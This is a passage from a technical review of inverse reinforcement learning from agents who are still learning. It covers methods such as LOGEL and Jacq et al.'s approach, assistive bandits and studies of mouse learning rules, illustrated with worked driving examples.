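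Adding one different driver would help, though more drives of the same kind would not. Suppose a fourth commuter saves four minutes without any last-second lane changes. Her true return is 4, so she ranks first. The three new comparisons change the gradient from zero to (4, −1). Only weights that penalise each lane change by between two thirds and twice the value of a minute reproduce the whole ranking.

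This correction depends on the ranking as well as on the fourth drive. If the people who rank the drives have the same blind spot and judge them only by the time saved, the fourth drive ties with the second and loses to the third. Without the tied pair, the gradient is (6, 3), and the reward again favours last-second lane changes.

Declared bounds do not remove the bias either. Suppose that under the true reward, moving over early is worth 3 units more than cutting across, but every demonstrator cuts across. If the observer assumes they lose at most 1 unit, he rules out the true reward. If he correctly allows for a loss of 3, he keeps the true reward, but also every reward under which cutting across is better. More demonstrators with the same habit would only repeat the same constraint.

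## Recovering a reward from a learner's successive updates

The commuters who all cut across late mislead an observer because none of them ever drops the habit. A driver who is still learning does change her habits, and the changes are evidence about what she wants. If a beginner commuting on the motorway improves steadily, T-REX can use the order of her drives as a ranking, without anyone having to rank them. Her changes also show which parts of her driving she adjusted and by how much, which a ranking leaves out.

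Methods that assume expert behaviour infer the wrong reward from a learner. For example, an expert driver pulls out from behind a lorry if reaching the clear lane is worth squeezing into the gap. A beginner may not yet make good use of the clear lane, so she gains less from pulling out and does it less often. An observer who assumes she is an expert will conclude that she dislikes tight gaps more than she does. Pooling the recordings of her first month does not help, because they come from many different policies.

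### Working backwards from a soft improvement

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, posed the problem of inferring a reward from a sequence of improving policies. Their learner values the entropy of her choices as well as the reward, with a weight of 1/β, as in maximum causal entropy. At each update she works out what every action is worth if she carries on with her current policy π₁, and then adopts the policy

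π₂(a|s) = exp(β Q₁(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q₁(s,b))

This step is a soft policy improvement. It has the same form as Boltzmann-rational choice, but Q₁ is calculated as if she will follow her old policy from the next step onwards, not the best one.

An observer who knows both policies can reverse the step. A reward that explains it is

r̄(s,a) = (1/β) [ log π₂(a|s) + γ × (expected divergence of π₂ from π₁ in the next state) ]

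The divergence is the average of log(π₁/π₂) over the actions that π₁ takes, and it is zero wherever the policy stays the same. log π₂ gives the value of each action up to a constant for each state, and the divergence term removes the part of that value due to later steps. If the policy has stopped changing, only (1/β) log π₂ remains, which is one of the rewards that Cao and colleagues derive for a demonstrator who has finished learning.

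In this example, β = 1, γ = 0.9, and squeezing into the gap gives the beginner a reward of −1. In the clear lane she can keep going for a reward of 2 or drift back behind another lorry for a reward of 0. Staying behind the first lorry is also worth 0. At first she chooses at random, so the clear lane gives her 1 on average, plus 0.69 for the entropy of her choice. Pulling out is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × 1.69 = 0.52. After one soft improvement, she pulls out 63 per cent of the time and, once in the clear lane, keeps going 88 per cent of the time.

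An observer who thinks she has finished learning assumes that she already expects to use the clear lane this well, which would make it worth 2.13 to her. He then has to set the reward for the gap at −1.39 to explain why she pulls out only 63 per cent of the time. The formula for learners gives −0.07 for pulling out, −0.99 for staying, −0.13 for keeping going and −2.13 for drifting back. If the observer also knows that staying and drifting back have zero reward, he can use potential shaping to convert these numbers into the true rewards, −1 for the gap and 2 for the clear lane.

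An observer needs extra knowledge to identify the reward from a learner's updates. Jacq and colleagues prove that shaping a reward leaves every soft improvement unchanged, so watching someone learn through these improvements leaves the same ambiguity from shaping as watching an expert. If the reward depends only on the state and actions have deterministic outcomes, the observer can separate the reward from the shaping and recover it up to a constant.

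In practice, the observer has recordings of the learner's behaviour instead of policies. Jacq and colleagues fit a policy to the recordings from each stage of learning, estimate the divergences with a separate network, and calculate a reward for each update. Each of these rewards contains its own shaping, so they then fit one common reward together with a separate shaping term for every update. In large environments this fitting got stuck in poor solutions, so they start it from the logarithm of a policy cloned from the learner's last recordings. Part of the reward recovered in those environments may therefore reflect imitation of the learner's latest behaviour.

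The method was tested in a small grid where the best possible score was 5.68. The observer was first given exact knowledge of a random policy, which scored −19.7, and its soft improvement, which scored 0.72. From these it recovered a reward whose optimal policy scored 5.68. In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 recorded choices per update and assumed a β of 1.4 when the true value was 3.3. Some of the learners also used other algorithms.

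| How the learner improved | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer beat three of the four learners. He did slightly worse than the Q-learner, by less than the typical variation between runs.

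Jacq and colleagues also tested their method on four simulated robots that learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a gradient-based algorithm. On a scale where the first policy the observer saw scores 0 and the last one scores 1, a new policy trained on the recovered reward scored 1.54 for Reacher (a robot arm), 1.53 for Ant, 1.40 for HalfCheetah and −0.99 for Hopper. They suspect that the method failed on Hopper because the robot often falls over early in training and cannot get up, so the observer often sees it lying on the ground and infers that this position has a high reward. They did not test this explanation. The scores above 1 show that the recovered rewards were good enough to train policies that outperformed the last one observed, but this is weaker evidence of accurate recovery than a direct comparison with the true rewards.

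### A learner who follows the policy gradient

A soft improvement is supposed to make the policy better every time, but learners sometimes get worse. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi and colleagues assume only that the learner moves her policy parameters in the direction of the policy gradient, which can lower her return if the step is too long. They call their method LOGEL, for Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner. Its model of one update is

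θ′ = θ + α ∇ψ(θ) ω

where α is the learning rate, the size of the step. The zero-gradient condition for an expert sets ∇ψ(θ)ω to zero, whereas LOGEL sets it to the change in the parameters divided by α.

Suppose the beginner's policy has two parameters, how readily she pulls out and how far ahead she watches the traffic. Pulling out more readily adds 1 to her speed total and doesn't change her comfort total. Watching further ahead adds 1 to speed and 2 to comfort. The gradient of speed is therefore (1, 1) and the gradient of comfort is (0, 2). With α = 0.2, the observer sees her parameters change by (0.05, 0.35). The first change gives 0.2ω₁ = 0.05, so her weight on speed is 0.25. The second gives 0.2(ω₁ + 2ω₂) = 0.35, so her weight on comfort is 0.75.

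GIRL treats her as an expert and looks for the weights that make the gradient as short as possible. With weights that sum to one, the gradient is (ω₁, 2 − ω₁), and its squared length is

ω₁² + (2 − ω₁)² = 2ω₁² − 4ω₁ + 4

This is smallest when ω₁ = 1, so GIRL gives speed all the weight and comfort none. The beginner could still gain a lot of comfort by watching further ahead, and under GIRL this missed opportunity counts as evidence that she does not want comfort. The residual of 1.41 should at least make an observer suspicious, but he can't infer her weights from it.

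With several updates and noisy estimates, no weights fit every change exactly. LOGEL then minimises the total squared error

Σₜ ‖Δₜ − αₜ ∇ψₜ ω‖²

where Δₜ is the change in the parameters at update t. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution is

ω̂ = ( Σₜ αₜ² ∇ψₜᵀ∇ψₜ )⁻¹ ( Σₜ αₜ ∇ψₜᵀ Δₜ )

For the beginner's single update, the formula reduces to the equations 0.08ω₁ + 0.08ω₂ = 0.08 and 0.08ω₁ + 0.16ω₂ = 0.14, which again give ω₁ = 0.25 and ω₂ = 0.75. The observer doesn't need a planner. Unlike with GIRL, he also doesn't need to know in advance whether she likes or dislikes each feature, because he can infer this from the direction in which she moves.

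The matrix in the formula has an inverse only if the features respond to the policy in different ways. Potential shaping changes the return of every policy equally, so a combination of features that amounts to a shaping reward could have any weight. Ramponi and colleagues suggest penalising large weights when the matrix is singular or nearly singular. The penalty makes the answer unique, but it is an assumption about the learner rather than evidence.

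### When the learning rate is unknown

An observer who does not know the beginner's learning rate α can recover only the product of α and ω. If he assumes that α is 0.1, her update gives weights of 0.5 for speed and 1.5 for comfort. If he assumes 0.4, it gives 0.125 and 0.375. Comfort has three times the weight of speed either way, so he can recover the direction of ω but not its length. Requiring the weights to sum to one recovers 0.25 and 0.75, but he still cannot tell whether a beginner who changes her driving quickly cares a lot about speed and comfort or learns fast.

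The observer of a real driver does not know her policy parameters either, so LOGEL first clones a separate policy from the recordings of each stage and takes the differences between successive clones as the parameter changes. Fitting all the unknowns at once would in principle be better, but Ramponi and colleagues consider it impractical because it involves derivatives of the return of every order up to the number of updates.

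LOGEL then alternates between the weights and the learning rates. It fixes the learning rates and finds the best weights by least squares, then fixes the weights and calculates the best learning rate for each update:

αₜ = max( ε, gₜᵀΔₜ / gₜᵀgₜ ), where gₜ = ∇ψₜ ω

and ε is a small positive number. Without this lower limit, reversing the signs of all the weights and all the learning rates would fit the data equally well.

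Suppose the beginner makes another update of (0.025, 0.175) while the feature gradients stay the same. The observer starts with both learning rates at 1 and finds weights of 0.0375 and 0.1125, which reproduce the average of the two changes. Given these weights, the best learning rates are 1.33 for the first update and 0.67 for the second. Refitting the weights doesn't change them, so the algorithm stops. The weights are 0.25 and 0.75 when scaled to sum to one, and the observer has also learned that the beginner's learning rate halved.

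### Errors that more updates do not remove

Ramponi and colleagues bound the error in the weights for an observer who knows the policies and learning rates but has to estimate the Jacobians. With n trajectories for each of m policies, the error is at most of the order of

(M/λ) √( dq log(2/δ) / 2n ) × ( √( log(dq) / m ) + √(dq) )

with high probability. Here d is the number of policy parameters, q is the number of features, and M limits the size of the Jacobians. The number λ is small if the features are hard to tell apart, and δ sets the confidence level. More trajectories reduce the whole bound, while more updates reduce only the term that contains m. However long the observer watches, the term √(dq) stays.

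The remaining error is a bias that arises because the noise is in the Jacobian, which multiplies the weights. Suppose a feature's true gradient is 1 and its weight is 0.5, so that with α = 1 the policy parameter changes by 0.5 at every update. The observer's estimate of the gradient is 1.5 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, which is correct on average. Least squares divides the average product of the estimated gradient and the parameter change, 0.5, by the average squared estimate, (2.25 + 0.25)/2 = 1.25, and returns a weight of 0.4. Observing more updates would not correct this, but recording four times as many trajectories for each policy would halve the noise and raise the estimated weight to 0.47.

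Scaling the weights to sum to one does not correct this if some features are noisier than others. If another feature also has a weight of 0.5 and affects a different parameter, and the observer measures its gradient exactly, he will conclude that the weights are 0.44 and 0.56.

In their grid experiment, Ramponi and colleagues found that this bias did not seem to affect the recovered weights. A NeurIPS reviewer asked why, then, the error in the weights had not gone to zero.

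Cloning also introduces errors, and Ramponi and colleagues prove a second bound that includes them, for a single update by a learner with a Gaussian policy. Quadrupling the number of trajectories again halves the bound, which is larger if the learner visited only similar states. They set α to 1 in this analysis, but cloning errors matter more when the learner takes small steps, because the observer divides the parameter change by α. Suppose cloning overstates the change in the beginner's readiness to pull out by 0.01. At α = 0.2, her estimated scaled weight on speed rises from 0.25 to 0.29. At α = 0.02, her true change is only (0.005, 0.035), and the same error gives estimated weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on comfort, so the observer wrongly concludes that she values speed more than comfort.

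### LOGEL on simulated learners

Ramponi and colleagues built a grid with five regions and gave them reward weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the learner's policies and had plenty of trajectories, LOGEL recovered the weights from a single update. With only five short trajectories per policy, it needed several updates.

They then hid the policies and tested four kinds of learner, which used Q-learning, the G(PO)MDP policy gradient, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration. LOGEL recovered the weights for all four, although only one followed the policy gradient. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more updates than LOGEL on the Q-learning and soft value iteration learners. This is encouraging, but all four algorithms improve a policy towards higher reward in fairly regular steps.

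For the Hopper and Reacher robots, the learner used PPO and the observer saw updates 10 to 20, because the earlier ones were too noisy. LOGEL found a good reward for the Hopper, while the method of Jacq and colleagues failed again. On the Reacher, a new policy learned more slowly with LOGEL's reward, and a reviewer pointed out that Jacq and colleagues' method did significantly better there.

The Hopper comparison was uneven because LOGEL received two features, the distance the robot had just moved and the squared size of its action, while the older method had to learn a neural network from scratch. With the overall scale unknown, LOGEL only had to find the ratio between two weights. A reviewer thought these informative features could easily explain the difference in results. Two reviewers also found it odd that a policy trained on LOGEL's reward did better than the learner trained on the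 true reward, and here too, a good score does not show that the weights were right.

Ramponi and colleagues gave T-REX the same recordings, ranking later ones as better. T-REX found a fairly good reward for the Hopper, though not as good as LOGEL's, and failed on the Reacher. They call the comparison unfair because T-REX was not designed for this setting.

A preliminary driving test allows a direct comparison of weights. A simulated car learned to enter a busier road at a junction by adjusting the parameters of a non-differentiable set of rules. The observer approximated these rules with a simple differentiable policy and watched ten updates.

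| | Time | Jerk | Harsh slowing | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered weight | 0.0401 | 0.0174 | 0.0000 | 0.9424 |
| True weight | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.9980 |

LOGEL correctly found that crashes mattered most, but it underestimated how bad they are relative to delay. A crash is as bad as about 590 time steps of delay under the true weights and about 24 under the recovered weights, although Ramponi and colleagues describe the two sets as quite similar. A car that drove by the recovered reward would accept a crash risk about 25 times as high to save the same amount of time.

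### Sharing recordings between neighbouring policies

A learner who changes her policy after every drive leaves only one trajectory from each policy, which is rarely enough to clone it. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, group consecutive trajectories into bundles and clone one policy per bundle. They assume the learner follows the gradient at a small, known learning rate, so the policies within a bundle are nearly the same.

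Their bound on the squared distance between the cloned policy and the policy at the start of the bundle shows the trade-off:

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 log(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

B is the number of trajectories in a bundle, T is the length of each, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and ε is the largest change between consecutive policies. Larger bundles reduce the sampling error in the middle term but increase the other two terms, because they mix policies that are further apart. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001, T = 100 and log(|Π|/δ) = 10, the bound is 0.07 for bundles of ten and 0.36 for bundles of 100. The corresponding bound for cloning from a single trajectory is about 0.2.

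The reward can be any neural network, so the observer doesn't have to choose features. Training adjusts this network until its rewards account for the differences between the cloned policies of successive bundles. Differences between neural-network policies are hard to interpret because very different parameters can produce the same behaviour. Swapping two hidden units, for example, changes many parameters without changing any action. Sivakumar and colleagues reduce this problem by starting each clone from the previous one and by using only the last layer of parameters. LOGEL would face the same difficulty with a neural-network policy, as one of its reviewers pointed out.

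Sivakumar and colleagues tested the method on a learner that crossed a seven-by-seven grid to reach a goal worth 20, through squares with rewards between −5 and −2. They recorded 5,000 trajectories of 15 steps each and grouped them into bundles of 15. A new policy trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The learner's policy network had one hidden layer of 16 units. The observer's clones of it worked just as well with 8 or 24 units, but the score fell to 46.9 with 32. Estimates varied most for squares that the learner seldom visited. The observer could already estimate the rough shape of the reward from the first 750 trajectories.

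The bound does not explain this success. The experiment used γ = 0.999, which multiplies ε by about 56,000 in the first term. The squared distance between two policies cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00002. A policy that changed so slowly could shift its action probabilities by at most nine percentage points over all 5,000 trajectories, which would hardly count as learning. The proof also assumes that the policies in a bundle are independent, although each is an update of the previous one.

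### Noisy gradients from many learners

Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, use neither features nor cloning but require more direct observations. Many learners start from random parameters and take noisy gradient steps to increase the same expected return J(θ). An observer sees the parameters after every step, gets a noisy gradient from the difference between successive values, and tries to reconstruct J as a function of the parameters.

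If the observer could ask for the gradient of J at any point z, he could use Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves z a little way up the gradient and adds random noise. The noise keeps z from settling on a peak, and in the long run the time z spends near each point is proportional to exp(c J(z)), where c is the learners' step size divided by the observer's. The logarithm of that time therefore gives J up to an unknown additive constant.

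But the observer is passive and has to accept gradients at the points θ that the learners happen to reach. The algorithm of Krishnamurthy and Yin gives each gradient a weight that falls with its distance from z:

z′ = z + μ p(z) [ (c/2) K(θ − z) g + ∇p(z) ] + √μ p(z) w

Here g is the observed gradient, μ is the observer's step size and w is random noise. The learners' starting points have density p, which the observer must know. The terms containing p correct for some regions having more learners than others. K is the weight, or kernel. With a bell-shaped kernel, a gradient one standard deviation from z counts 61 per cent as much as one at z, and a gradient three standard deviations away counts about 1 per cent as much.

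Suppose z spends 7.4 times as long near an average speed of 110 km/h as it does near 100. If c is 1, the expected return is ln 7.4 ≈ 2 units higher at 110. An observer who doesn't know the learners' step size doesn't know c either, and so recovers J only up to scale, much as LOGEL recovers only the direction of ω.

Krishnamurthy and Yin prove that the algorithm produces samples from the right distribution as its step size and kernel width shrink. Their version with several kernels does not need p and suits problems with many parameters. The passive versions rely on learners whose paths cover the range of interest, so an observer watching one person learn to drive would learn only about the styles of driving she passed through. Krishnamurthy and Yin also describe an active version, in which the observer asks for the gradient at z and the learner supplies a noisy one from a nearby point. Every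 version recovers J, which is less portable than a reward for each state and action because it mixes the reward with the effects of the road. J ranks styles of driving on this motorway but cannot be used to predict what would be best on another. Because the step size stays constant, the algorithm can also follow a return that changes over time.

### Learners who affect one another

Ramponi and colleagues motivate their work partly with multi-agent settings, where each agent may need to know what the others want before any of them is an expert. Suppose two beginners meet every day where two lanes merge. How much a driver gains by waiting depends on how readily the other lets her in, so each driver's Jacobian depends on both policies. An observer can still estimate it from recordings made while both policies were fixed, treating the other driver as part of the traffic, and then apply LOGEL's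 least-squares formula to each driver separately. This works if each driver follows her own gradient and ignores the other's learning. Jacq and colleagues mention a 2018 method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, whose agents predict their opponents' updates and try to influence them. If one driver holds back today to teach the other to give way tomorrow, her update is not the gradient of her current return, and LOGEL would wrongly attribute her waiting to a preference for it.

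### Is it better to wait until she has learned?

Several of LOGEL's reviewers questioned whether an observer should study the learning phase. One suggested that ordinary IRL or cloning, applied to the learner's later behaviour, might be a very strong competitor. Ramponi and colleagues argue that beginners visit dangerous situations that experts avoid, and so show what they want to stay away from. An expert driver may never come close to a crash, so her recordings give little evidence of how bad she thinks one would be. But the reviewers noted that the experiments in the main paper did not compare LOGEL with methods that learn from experts, so the experiments do not show how much the early recordings add.

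Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since worked out what an observer can learn if he assumes only that the learner eventually does well. They consider a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall from the best possible behaviour shrinks towards zero. The observer can always identify what the learner should do. When she faces a single repeated choice with rewards between 0 and 1, he can name the last action she took as her favourite, and his total loss will be at most hers plus 1.

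No algorithm can guarantee more than this for every no-regret learner. A driver who takes the motorway every day has no regret if it is the best road or if all the roads are equally good, so an observer can't tell which is true from her choices. LOGEL avoids this limit only by assuming a particular rule for the learner's updates, and it too would learn nothing from a driver who never changes her route.

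The observer can recover more if the learner makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on estimates that approach the true values. In the method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the observer takes the overall frequency of each action and finds the reward that would produce those frequencies under the Boltzmann model, as if the learner had not been learning. Suppose a person chooses evenly between A and B for her first 100 choices and then picks A 80 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the true difference in reward is 1.39. After 1,000 choices she has picked A about 770 times, and the estimate is 1.21. After 10,000 it is 1.37, because her first 100 choices are a much smaller share of the total.

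If the learner's errors shrink quickly enough, the average error of this estimate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices. The estimate converges slowly for options she rarely takes, and the observer has to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not capture people's limited ability to plan, since a perfect Boltzmann learner would eventually have to estimate the value of every action correctly. The method also needs the learner to keep making the same kind of choice long after she has learned. LOGEL needs only a few updates, but its answer depends on the assumption that each update follows the gradient.

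## What people's learning reveals, and whether it follows a gradient

Recordings of a beginner can reveal more about the person's preferences than recordings of an expert, even though the beginner makes more mistakes. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) compares simulated learners with a Boltzmann-rational expert whose policy never changes. Each learner starts with a value estimate of zero for every action and makes Boltzmann choices based on her estimates. After each trajectory, she moves the estimates for the actions she took towards what she experienced.

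The learners differ in how they calculate that experience. A Q-learner adds the reward she just received to her discounted estimate of the next state's value. A learner who uses direct evaluation adds up the discounted rewards she actually collected from that point on. A method called TD(λ) blends the two, with λ running from 0 for Q-learning to 1 for direct evaluation.

The observer knows the learner's method but not her reward. For each candidate reward, he simulates what she would have learned so far and calculates how probable her next trajectory would then be. He uses these probabilities to update his beliefs about her reward by Bayes' rule.

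### When a beginner reveals more than an expert

In Giles and Chan's simplest example, one action gives an apple with probability 1 − ε and a banana otherwise, and another action does the reverse. Suppose β is 2, and a person gains 1 from the fruit she likes and loses 1 from the other. If ε is 0, an expert picks the right action 98 per cent of the time. If ε is 0.5, both actions give the same mixture of fruit, so an expert's choices don't show which fruit she likes.

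A beginner does not know that the actions are equivalent. If her first action gives her an apple and she likes apples, her estimate for that action rises to 0.5 and she repeats it 73 per cent of the time. If she dislikes apples, she repeats it 27 per cent of the time. Her second choice is therefore evidence about whether she likes apples, whatever the value of ε.

A learner's behaviour can also distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping and so look the same in an expert's behaviour. Suppose the commuter is in the clear lane with one step left, where keeping going is worth 2 and drifting back behind a lorry is worth 0. A potential of 2 in the clear lane changes these rewards to 0 and −2. An expert values keeping going 2 units more than drifting back in both cases. But a beginner who has kept going once and never drifted back now values keeping going at 1 under the original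 reward and at 0 under the shaped one. With β = 1, she keeps going again 73 per cent of the time under the original reward and 50 per cent under the shaped one.

Giles and Chan tested this in a problem with four states, three actions and four rewards that differed only by shaping. After 500 trajectories from a direct-evaluation learner with β = 5, the observer was almost certain of the true reward, but he learned nothing from an expert's trajectories. Jacq and colleagues proved that shaping leaves their learner's updates unchanged, but that learner computes every action's value exactly. Giles and Chan's learner updates only the actions she has tried, so the observer needs to know what she expected from the others. If the beginner with the shaped reward had initially expected −2 from both actions, she too would repeat her first choice 73 per cent of the time.

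In a slippery five-by-five grid with 25 candidate rewards, the Q-learner could reveal more than the expert when choices were noisy (β = 2), but the expert revealed more when they were precise (β = 10). In random problems with three to six states, each of the Q-learner's trajectories revealed less than one of the expert's, but her trajectories together revealed more, usually within the first 30. Giles and Chan attribute the learner's advantage to her changing behaviour, which shows how she values many outcomes, including poor ones, while an expert keeps demonstrating the same near-optimal behaviour. In all these comparisons, the observer knew the learner's method, her β and her starting estimates, which he would not know for a real person.

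### Mistaking a learner for an expert

When the observer in the grid treated the Q-learner as an expert, 181 trajectories barely raised the probability he gave the true reward above its initial 4 per cent. The earliest trajectories misled him most, and later ones less, as her policy approached an expert's. Giles and Chan see this as a justification for letting people practise before researchers record them. Treating an expert as a learner also made the observer's inference worse.

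Wrong assumptions about how the person learns did less harm. When the person learned using TD(λ) with λ = 0.5, an observer who assumed any λ between 0 and 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent.

Mistaking a learner for an expert can do lasting damage if the observer also influences what the learner experiences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still discovering her own preferences. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options whose average rewards are unknown. In each round, the person suggests an option, the robot chooses that option or another, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees her suggestions but never the rewards.

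Suppose the commuter suggests a route to her navigation system each morning and the system decides. If she knew her preferences and made only random slips, the system could follow her most frequent suggestion, and its total expected regret would stay finite however long she used it. This rule can fail permanently if she is still learning. Suppose she knows that half of motorway trips are good, but has never tried the side road and doesn't know that 70 per cent of trips there are good. If her first side-road trip is bad and she always suggests the route with the best record, she goes back to suggesting the motorway. The system soon settles on the motorway too, and from then on she has an average of 0.2 fewer good trips a day than she would on the side road.

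Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can avoid this trap if the person suggests the option with the best record more often than any other. The robot keeps trying every option, at ever longer intervals, and otherwise follows her most frequent suggestion. Her records become accurate, and the average regret per round falls to zero.

A poor learner can be easier for a robot to help than a good one. A person who follows "win-stay-lose-shift" repeats the last option if it gave a reward and otherwise switches at random. On her own, she keeps making mistakes at a constant rate. But if every reward is either 0 or 1, the robot can always infer the last reward from her next suggestion, so it can choose as well as if it had seen the rewards. More generally, for the robot to choose the best of N options with an error rate of f, a person's suggestions must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits about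 which option is best. For four options and a 10 per cent error rate, that is 0.8 bits.

Chan and colleagues trained robots to assist simulated people over 50 rounds with four options. People who used win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5 with assistance, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. The table shows how much assistance changed the total reward.

| How the person learns | Robot knows her strategy | Robot assumes she usually picks the best so far | Robot assumes she knows what she likes |
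|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best. The Gittins index is nearly optimal without help, so even a robot with the right model made it slightly worse. The upper credible limit favours options that might be good, and researchers have used it as a model of human behaviour. It is the only strategy here that a robot improved while assuming the person already knew her preferences. This assumption could therefore hurt performance less with real people than most of the table suggests, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test real people.

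### Do animals follow the policy gradient?

LOGEL infers a learner's reward by assuming that she follows the policy gradient. Neuroscientists have done the reverse, training animals with a known reward and inferring how they learn. *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2020) studied 13 mice over 6,000 trials each. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned water by turning a wheel to report the side. The paper described each mouse's policy with one weight for the pattern and another for a bias towards one side.

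They then tested REINFORCE, a rule that estimates the policy gradient from single trials:

change in weight k = ± α r (1 − p) xₖ

Here r is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for an error, p is the probability of the action the mouse took, and xₖ is the input that the weight multiplies. The sign is positive when the mouse chooses right and negative when it chooses left. A correct choice changes the policy a lot if it was improbable and little if it was probable, and an error doesn't change it.

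REINFORCE with a single learning rate accounted for 30 per cent of the average change in the weights, with the rest modelled as noise. Giving each weight its own learning rate and subtracting a baseline from the reward raised this to 92 per cent. The 30 per cent is weaker evidence against the gradient hypothesis than it seems, because REINFORCE accounted for only 53 per cent of the change in a simulated mouse that followed it with added noise. But separate learning rates improved the fit for most of the mice, which suggests that those mice did not simply follow the gradient. Ashwood and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 rats that learned to compare two tones.

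Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, fitted related models to 31 mice, with a median of 12,708 trials each. Policy-gradient learning fitted the choices better than a standard model that learns the value of each action. The best baselines were negative, which makes a mouse more likely to repeat an error. With a baseline of −0.5, for example, a correct choice counts as 1.5 and an error as 0.5. In the raw data, the mice also did worse than usual after errors.

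A negative baseline does not greatly distort a reward estimate based on many trials, because the baseline's effects cancel on average, as they do in GIRL's gradient estimates. But an observer who interpreted single updates might conclude that the mouse found errors rewarding.

Learning rates do not cancel when they differ between policy parameters. Suppose the beginner on the motorway has weights of 0.25 on speed and 0.75 on comfort, and her two policy parameters would normally change by 0.05 and 0.35. If she adjusts her readiness to pull out three times as fast, the changes are 0.15 and 0.35. LOGEL allows only one learning rate per update, so it returns weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which reverses her priorities. The fit is exact, so the observer cannot detect the error from the residual. Geadah and Pillow note that learning rate and reward are also interchangeable in their model of the mice,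 many of which learned one side faster than the other.

They also found that learning rates change over time. The rates eventually rose when training introduced faint patterns gradually, but fell sharply when the mice saw all the patterns from the start. LOGEL can handle this if the learning rates of all the parameters rise or fall together.

Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, replaced the formula with a neural network that learns how stimuli, choices and rewards change the weights. They trained it on some mice and tested it on others. The log-likelihood of the new mice's choices was −60,576 with REINFORCE, −60,360 with the network and −59,892 with a version that also used information from earlier trials. The best version improved on REINFORCE by only about 1 per cent, although the difference was statistically clear. Updates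 after errors again lowered accuracy, and updates were larger after several rewarded trials in a row. Networks trained from different random starting points fitted about equally well but gave somewhat different rules. Liu and colleagues also pooled the mice, which can hide individual differences.

If people also learn faster after a run of successes, an observer will overestimate how much they value whatever they are adjusting at the time. For example, a beginner driver whose good drives are mostly on quiet mornings would seem to care more than she does about what matters in light traffic.

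There is less evidence for people. Ashwood and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Li and Daw to support the view that people update policies rather than values, but note that most models of human choice use values. Results from mice may not apply to people, because people also rely on other kinds of memory. *Adolescent and adult mice use both incremental reinforcement learning and short term memory* (2024) reports that the number of associations mice had to learn at once barely affected them, and concludes that they were not using working memory the way people do.

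### Exploration, forgetting and sudden insight

Learners sometimes give up reward now to learn faster. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) discusses a 2023 experiment by Masís and colleagues that found this trade-off in rats, for whom slower responses meant fewer immediate rewards. Suppose the beginner holds back for a while to study the traffic, so her readiness to pull out falls by 0.05 instead of rising by the same amount. LOGEL then returns weights of −0.33 on speed and 1.33 on comfort, as if she disliked getting to work quickly.

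Forgetting also changes a policy for reasons unrelated to the reward. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model of a learning task in which the estimated values of unchosen options decay over time. In this model, differences between participants come from how fast they forget, rather than from different learning rates for good and bad surprises, as in the standard model it started from. It also predicts that people will be slower to return to an option that has become the best if they have not chosen it for a long time. In Geadah and Pillow's mice, however, removing a forgetting term from the model made no significant difference to the fit. If forgetting reduced the beginner's gain in watching ahead from 0.35 to 0.25, LOGEL's estimate of her weight on comfort would fall from 0.75 to 0.67.

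Sudden improvements are harder to reconcile with small gradient steps. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021) reports an abrupt change of policy in at least half the animals, which was not visible in the smooth average learning curve. In *A tactile discrimination task to study neuronal dynamics in freely-moving mice* (2025), five of 12 mice became about five times as successful at holding back when a trial required it, all roughly 60 per cent of the way through a training stage. People show similar jumps when they learn to sort objects into categories. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (2015) contrasts these jumps with the gradual improvement of ALCOVE, a category-learning model that uses gradient descent.

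However, other gradient-based learners can improve suddenly. Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, asked 99 people to judge the direction of moving dots. Partway through, the colour of the dots began to predict the right answer, but nobody told the participants. Forty-nine of them improved more abruptly than anyone in a control group of 20 for whom colour never became useful. Some of the simple neural networks trained by gradient descent with a constant learning rate showed the same sudden switches, after varying delays.

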